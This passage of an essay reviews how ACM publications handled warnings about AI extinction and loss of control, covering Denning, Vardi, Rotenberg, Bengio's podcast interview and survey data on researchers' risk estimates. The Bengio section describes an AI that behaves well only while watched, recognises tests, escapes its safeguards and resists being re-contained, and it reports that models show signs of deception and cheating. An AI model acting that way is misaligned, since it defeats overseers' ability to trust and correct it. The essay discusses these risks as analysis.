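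The study also doesn't directly cover computing professionals who refused to sign, some of whom were calmer about AI while others were worried but disliked the letter. It is of little help in understanding the extinction statement either, because Struckman and Kupiec did most of their interviews in late April and early May, before the statement came out. People could sign the pause letter for the sake of one part and ignore the rest, but it is much harder to sign a single sentence about extinction without meaning it.

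### Denning: worry about trust, not about the end of humanity

Peter Denning, a past president of the ACM and a professor at the US Naval Postgraduate School, wrote about language models in the magazine's opinion pages. His 2023 columns included *Can Generative AI Bots Be Trusted?* and *The Smallness of Large Language Models*.

Denning's earlier column, in the June issue, does not discuss the warnings. The issue was ready before the extinction statement came out, and the column is about whether people can rely on what chatbots write. He asked ChatGPT what to consider when transporting Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge, and it wrote a paragraph about weight, width and speed. It gave 7.5 as the answer to a sum that comes to 3, and it scored 15% on a quiz from his operating systems class. Newer models have no trouble with sums like that, so these examples have dated, but his explanation was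 more general. Chatbots produce text that is probable given their training data, and probable text can be false. The longest-term danger the column describes is that chatbots will fill the internet with their own output, train on it and degenerate into babble.

Denning discussed extinction in the later column, but not Hinton's or Bengio's arguments. He began with a widely repeated claim, drawn from a 2022 survey, that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that humanity will go extinct because it cannot control AI. Melanie Mitchell, who debated on LeCun's side in Toronto, had checked the claim and found that only 162 out of 4,271 people answered that question, so half was 81 people. Denning thought this was hardly a solid basis for such an important claim.

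He was right to be suspicious, but the main problem is that the people who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it, as with the students' 37 volunteers. The size of the group matters less. If the 162 people were a random sample of AI researchers, the true share would probably be within about eight percentage points of the result.

Denning next treated the fear of losing control to machines that outsmart us as a fear of sentient machines, which is common in films, and replied that there is no evidence language models can become sentient. This did not address Hinton's and Bengio's arguments, which do not depend on sentience. A machine that pursues a goal competently could be dangerous whether or not it feels anything. The Future of Life Institute had already made nearly the same point. In a passage that Struckman and Kupiec quote, it said the risk comes from AI's competence, "not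 from how it feels, but what it does".

He also argued that a language model can never hold more than a small part of human knowledge. A computer can store only what people can express as strings of bits, and a description of a skill such as playing an instrument doesn't give anyone the skill. He compared this limit with a result from the theory of computation. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so all programs could in principle be put in one endless list. No list could contain all mathematical functions, so there are some that no program computes. This is only an analogy, because nobody has shown that human thinking involves such functions. The argument also does not address the risk, because a machine would not need to know everything people know in order to harm them. It could design a dangerous virus, for example, without being able to play an instrument.

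Denning nonetheless sympathised with calls for companies to stop selling these systems until they met safety and ethical standards. The pause letter requested a halt to training, not sales. Denning wondered whether by 2024 everyone would conclude that GPT could never stop making awful mistakes and would refuse to use it for anything critical. Instead, companies kept building language models into more of their products, and the models became much more capable.

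Outside the magazine, Denning accepted that AI might contribute to a catastrophe. In *Large Language Models Are Small-Minded*, he and Arquilla wanted to calm "unreasonable fears" so that people could attend to economic disruption and inaccurate models. But they also warned that a military AI race could make war more thinkable and raise the risk of nuclear escalation. This scenario is close to the one Marcus described to AFP, and it does not involve sentient AI.

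### The missing dissenter

Other publications reported LeCun's disagreement with his fellow laureates. A week after the date on the pause letter, the trade site BigDATAwire (2023) quoted him as saying that he disagreed with the letter's premise, and noted that he, Hinton and Bengio had won the Turing Award together. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) reported that he had not signed the extinction statement. In June, Taylor's *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023) reported that LeCun considered the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous".

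A limited search of CACM and ACM TechNews, the society's digest of news from other outlets, found no article devoted to LeCun's dissent, no item on the extinction statement, and nothing on Hinton's resignation except Marcus's post. The search may have missed some coverage. The opinion titles CACM listed around June 2023 cover trust in chatbots, buying AI systems, digital monopolies and mentoring researchers, and none refers to the warnings.

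The print schedule partly explains why the magazine covered the dispute so little. A monthly magazine that sends opinion pieces to reviewers will be slow to cover an argument taking place in interviews and on social media. But the website publishes every business day, and the dispute ran from spring to autumn. There is no evidence that the ACM wanted to avoid publicising a quarrel among its own prizewinners, and the magazine also published little about the warnings themselves.

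Late in the year, Marcus published a piece about the quarrel, which his newsletter's *Sitemap* (2023) lists as "Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O". It is not among the posts CACM lists. The newest post on CACM's list is about self-driving cars, and Marcus had published that one earlier, so the blog may have stopped republishing him by then rather than rejected the piece.

Denning's later column was the closest the magazine came to presenting LeCun's side, but it made a different and weaker argument against Hinton and Bengio. Denning thought language models could never match people and saw no other candidate for AGI on the horizon. LeCun expected machines to match people eventually, and based his case against a takeover on their motives. The magazine's readers had not yet seen that case.

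## How did its columnists and the ACM's podcast treat the warnings after 2023?

Four ACM pieces about AI from 2024 and 2025 also leave out LeCun's case against a machine takeover. Bengio's interview on the ACM's podcast and Marc Rotenberg's article about the 2024 Nobel Prizes mention Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. The columns by Moshe Vardi and Peter Denning mention none of the three, although both discuss AI as a danger to society.

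### Bengio and the caged bear

In May 2024, Bengio was a guest on ACM ByteCast (2024), an interview podcast from the ACM's Practitioners Board that is separate from the magazine. He told the host, Rashmi Mohan, that ChatGPT had surprised him. He had expected fluent conversation to take at least ten more years. Researchers already knew that larger networks with more data get steadily better at predicting the next word, but nobody could tell from that trend that better prediction would produce fluent conversation.

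He explained his fear of losing control of AI with the example of training a cat by rewarding and scolding it. You want the cat to stay off the kitchen table all the time, but it will probably learn to stay off only while you are around, because that is when you scold it.

Bengio then replaced the cat with a grizzly bear in a strong cage. The bear represents an AI more capable than its trainers, and the cage represents their safety measures. The trainers give the bear fish when it behaves well. It wants the fish and doesn't care about pleasing them, but it has to obey to get fed while the cage holds. If it works out how to open the lock, it can take the fish from their hands. It then has a reason, even without malice, to stop them from putting it back in the cage, since that would cut off its supply. Bengio said that nobody has a proof, "or even strong argument", that the cage will hold.

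In 2023 Bengio had compared such a system to an animal that controls an electrode in its own brain. In the bear comparison, a tame bear and a caged bear waiting for its chance behave the same way, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of what a system would do if it could escape. Bengio told Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". He said some leading models had begun to show signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness, which includes recognising a test. A model that recognises a test could behave well only because it is being watched.

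The weak point in the bear comparison is that a bear wants fish before anyone trains it, because evolution made it hungry. Training an AI with rewards strengthens whatever behaviour earned them, but this need not make the system want the reward itself. It might end up wanting what its trainers meant, or something else. LeCun's argument that machines have no inherited drives applies here. Bengio's story shows how a takeover could happen, but he admitted that "we don't know if these things are going to happen".

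Mohan did not raise this or any other objection. She said Bengio had made "some very valid points" and moved on to biased data and the public's trust in chatbots. He answered that bias is the same problem as the cat's, since designers don't want a racist system but sometimes build one. Mohan had introduced him as one of three prizewinners, but she never asked why another of them disagreed with him. A debate was unlikely because ByteCast is a show about people's careers.

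Bengio wanted both scientific and political remedies in place before AGI, which he thought might be a few years or a couple of decades away. The scientific work is to understand large networks, find out what can go wrong and reduce the risk. He hoped above all for guarantees like those for bridges, where a builder can estimate the probability of collapse and a regulator can insist that it be very small. Machine learning offers nothing comparable. Bengio thought probabilistic guarantees were possible for AI, though some people think the goal is hopeless. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his latest research pointed to a technical solution and that his optimism had risen "by a big margin".

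A safe design doesn't help if somebody ignores it, so Bengio also called for national laws, treaties and ways to enforce them. He wanted several countries to govern AGI projects together, because a person, company or government could use even perfectly obedient AI to dominate everyone else. He compared the task to climate change, which politicians took seriously only after the public did, and warned that this time we probably don't have 30 years. Mohan suggested making the task a United Nations goal.

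### Vardi: a field too divided to act

Vardi became editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM in 2008 and stepped down to senior editor in 2017, according to the magazine's *Considering the Impact of Technology on Society*. His 2024 column there, *Is Computing a Discipline in Crisis?*, relied on a large survey of AI researchers. He took the survey's main message to be that they have "deep concerns about where the field is heading". He noted that extinction often dominates the discussion, but that the researchers were also worried about false information, manipulation, authoritarian control and inequality.

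Like Bengio, Vardi compared the problem to climate change, which individuals cannot solve alone. He doubted that AI researchers could act together. He searched for the word "risk" in the 2024 call for papers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, and found only a warning that submissions breaking the rules "risk being removed without consideration". He acknowledged that the conference has a code of ethics and may review papers for harm.

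The field also has too many organisations. The ACM's special interest group on AI sponsors no major AI conference. AAAI runs one conference, a separate society runs the international one, and attempts to bring the two together have failed. Yet another body runs NeurIPS, which drew more than 13,000 people in 2023. Vardi thought the split between universities and industry was even deeper, because companies put profit first and have far more data and computing power than academics do.

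He asked for a professional society to convene and moderate a conversation about the future of AI. This would revive the work of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which dissolved in 2013. It is a much smaller request than Bengio's call for treaties, and a society could do it without taking a side.

Two readers commented below the column. One, a former member of the dissolved group, offered to help restart it. The other rejected Vardi's premise and wrote that AI was still overpromising and underdelivering. This reader thought modern "Imitation Intelligence" was fooling people as Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot Eliza had in the 1960s. Fluent text doesn't prove understanding, but the reader also concluded that the programs cannot be trusted, which is a reason to have the conversation Vardi asked for.

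### How worried were the researchers?

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) conducted the survey in autumn 2023 and reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in at least one of six leading AI venues during the previous year, about 15% of those they contacted. To test whether wording affected the answers, they wrote three versions of the question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" and showed each respondent at most one.

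| Cause of the catastrophe in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. The question's wording also affected the answers, so these numbers are rough impressions. People who answered the question about losing control of AI gave higher figures for extinction than those asked about AI advances in general, even though losing control is only one way those advances could cause extinction and so cannot be the more likely cause. The gap between the two means is larger than chance would normally produce.

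Results from 2023 address Denning's complaint about the 162 people behind the 2022 figure. That year, 661 people answered the same question about control, and the median was again 10%.

About 68% of the respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. False information was the most common worry, and 86% said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. About 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, but respondents were split over the pace of progress, with 35% preferring it slower and 38% faster.

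The main criticism was that the survey's questions encouraged alarming answers. Thomas Dietterich, co-author of CACM's mild 2015 article on AI risk, declined to take part after reading them. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required people to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine better than humans at every task. The objection about this assumption is fair for a separate question on the long-run effects of such a machine, where 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, but the three extinction questions don't include it. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis, which is harder to answer because the survey did not ask them to back up their figures.

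Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part in the survey and regretted it, because the questions gave no mechanism for extinction. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, had received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, noted that the survey left out the conferences on AI ethics, including the ACM's own.

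Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was worth doing at least one survey to find out whether most AI researchers take existential risk seriously. Her team had contacted more people and added venues in response to earlier criticism, and she had written a piece on the arguments against expecting extinction. Her defence works for Vardi's use of the survey, because he cited it to show that researchers are worried, and it is much better evidence of that than of the actual risk. However, the 85% who did not reply may have been less worried.

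### Vardi's own odds

In 2024 Vardi did not say how likely he thought extinction was. Shapira pressed him for a number in *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*, an episode of the podcast Doom Debates released on 3 March 2026. Vardi agreed to "less than one percent" for extinction by 2050, but said such figures are made up. He put the chance that we are "screwed" at 50%. By this he meant mass unemployment, the political resentment that follows it, and people forgetting how to think hard because machines do it for them.

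Hinton puts the chance of doom from AI at 10–20%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), though he too calls such numbers wild guesses. LeCun said doom from AI was "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. Vardi sounds closer to LeCun, but his figure covers only the period to 2050, while Axios reported no end date for Hinton's.

Vardi accepts more of the case for worry than one would guess from his number. He regards the brain as a physical machine and sees no reason people could not build a more intelligent one. He would bet against human-level AI by 2030, partly because of LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world, but he would not bet against it by 2050. He is optimistic mostly because of human precautions. Governments have kept nuclear weapons under control so far, for instance by requiring two people to launch a missile. Yet he said that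 humans "have not proved to be very wise as a species".

He had always imagined a disaster in which AI decided to destroy humanity, but during the conversation he came to think it more plausible that people would put AI in charge of nuclear forces in a confrontation between the United States and China, and then lose control of events. Marcus and Denning had described similar dangers in 2023.

To explain why he ignores very small risks, Vardi said he would drive from Houston to Austin for a well-paid talk if the chance of dying were one in a million, but not if it were 1%. "Less than one percent" covers both one in a million and nine in a thousand. The driver in his example risks only his own life, but even a one-in-a-thousand chance of everyone dying would mean an expected loss of about eight million lives.

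Vardi had also signed the extinction statement, but he told Shapira that "the main issue to me was not necessarily the extinction." He said he wanted society, not technology companies alone, to decide where AI goes. He had signed the pause letter with reservations too.

### Rotenberg: the innovator who wants rules

In October 2024 Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics for work that enabled machine learning with neural networks. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that both warned of the risks of their discoveries.

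Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, wrote about Hinton's Nobel Prize in Communications of the ACM's *Nobel Prizes and AI*. He presented Hinton as one of a line of distinguished scientists who make breakthroughs and also call for regulation. The line began with the Silicon Valley computer scientists who warned about AI warfare in the 1980s and founded the group whose work Vardi wanted to revive. Rotenberg also included Bengio and Stuart Russell. He quoted Hinton's wish to "blow the whistle" about machines "getting control over us", and reported that Hinton had endorsed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required a way to shut down AI systems no longer under human control.

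This was friendlier to the warnings than anything else CACM's regular contributors wrote in these years, but it did not explain why Hinton thought machines might take control. Rotenberg mentioned LeCun only as a fellow winner of the Turing Award. LeCun is as much an innovator as Hinton and Bengio, so leaving out his views makes the link between inventing AI and wanting to restrain it look stronger than it is.

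Rotenberg also thought that the year's prizes together might be a statement about AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had shared the chemistry prize for predicting the structures of proteins, and Daron Acemoglu had shared the economics prize for work on how institutions affect prosperity. Rotenberg read the three prizes, including Hinton's, as the promise of AI, its peril and the way forward. However, separate committees handle the prizes, and Hinton won his for discoveries made decades before his warnings.

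### Denning: no superintelligence, but plenty to fear

Denning returned to the future of AI in *Three AI Futures*, published in Communications of the ACM in September 2025. One of the three was Ray Kurzweil's, in which machines reach AGI by 2029 and people merge with them by 2045. Denning thought it unlikely because it depends on three assumptions he found doubtful. Language models would have to develop into AGI even though they make things up. A new technology would have to be ready each time an old one stopped improving. Intelligence would have to be computable, although nobody knows how to describe skills or common sense in a form a computer can process.

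The second future came from S.M. Sohn's book *The Last AI of Humanity*, in which automation advances through four levels. AI first assists workers, then does their jobs, then runs companies and finally runs governments. Sohn expects the last level to bring abundance for everyone, but Denning expected "human subjugation by uncaring machines", and he thought the process had begun. Companies already hide behind chatbots that cannot make exceptions, employers use software to watch workers, and some governments use AI to score their citizens' behaviour. All of this can happen without AGI if organisations keep handing over decisions because it is cheaper.

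Businesses are pursuing the third future, in which many autonomous AI agents provide useful services. Denning feared that careless versions of it would speed up the climb.

Denning predicted that AI systems in charge of large networks, without human oversight, "will set their own goals" and seek to control people. This is close to Hinton's warning about subgoals, which Denning did not mention. In 2023 he had treated the fear of losing control as a fear of sentient machines, but by 2025 he was describing a loss of control that involves no sentience. He still attributed that loss to people giving control away bit by bit, whereas Hinton argued that a capable machine would also have reasons to take it.

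### Denning's doubts in late 2026

Later progress has weakened Denning's doubt about unreliable language models. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, predicted that models might be able to do all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. Communications of the ACM's *The End of the Coder?* also reports that Boris Cherny, who leads the company's programming tool, said soon afterward that AI was writing all of his code. By late 2026 models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Models still make things up, but this matters less when a programmer can test the code or a computer can check a proof.

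AI advanced even faster in mathematics than the experts expected. In 2023, the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each, within 27 years. AI produced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. The same researchers supplied the extinction estimates, so this error is a reason to distrust their forecasts in general, but it doesn't show whether they set the risk too high or too low.

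The argument about common sense is harder to test. Denning is right that nobody can write common sense down as rules, but a neural network doesn't need them because it learns from examples. Bengio had made this point on ACM ByteCast, recalling that early AI researchers typed in knowledge by hand and that learning offered a way around this. Physical skill remains a better example for Denning, because success with code and proofs doesn't show that a machine can wire a house. LeCun's work on world models starts from much the same gap.

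Progress has therefore weakened the sceptics' arguments about timing, but it has not shown that machines will try to take over. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, judged that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Denning's own fear looks more pressing than when he wrote, because organisations will hand more decisions to agents that do the work well.

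Some of the magazine's contributors had other priorities. In *Computing Is Indeed a Discipline in Crisis*, the follow-up to his 2024 column, Vardi described the crisis as a shortage of money for American academic research while companies spent tens of billions of dollars pursuing AGI. The April 2026 issue (Communications of the ACM, 2026) has opinion pieces on AI and geopolitics, the hiring of junior programmers, and friendships with chatbots, but none of their titles refers to extinction or loss of control.

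The issue does mention the subject in a column about clock errors by Vinton Cerf, a Google vice president and former ACM president. Many older devices count seconds in a variable that will run out of room in 2036 or 2038, and they may then behave as if it were 1900 or 1901. "Setting aside all the various apocalyptic scenarios" about AI, Cerf found such errors "just as scary because of their predictability". Engineers know to the second when the clocks will fail. Cerf did not say whether he believed the AI scenarios, and he asked his readers for practical ways to fix the clocks.
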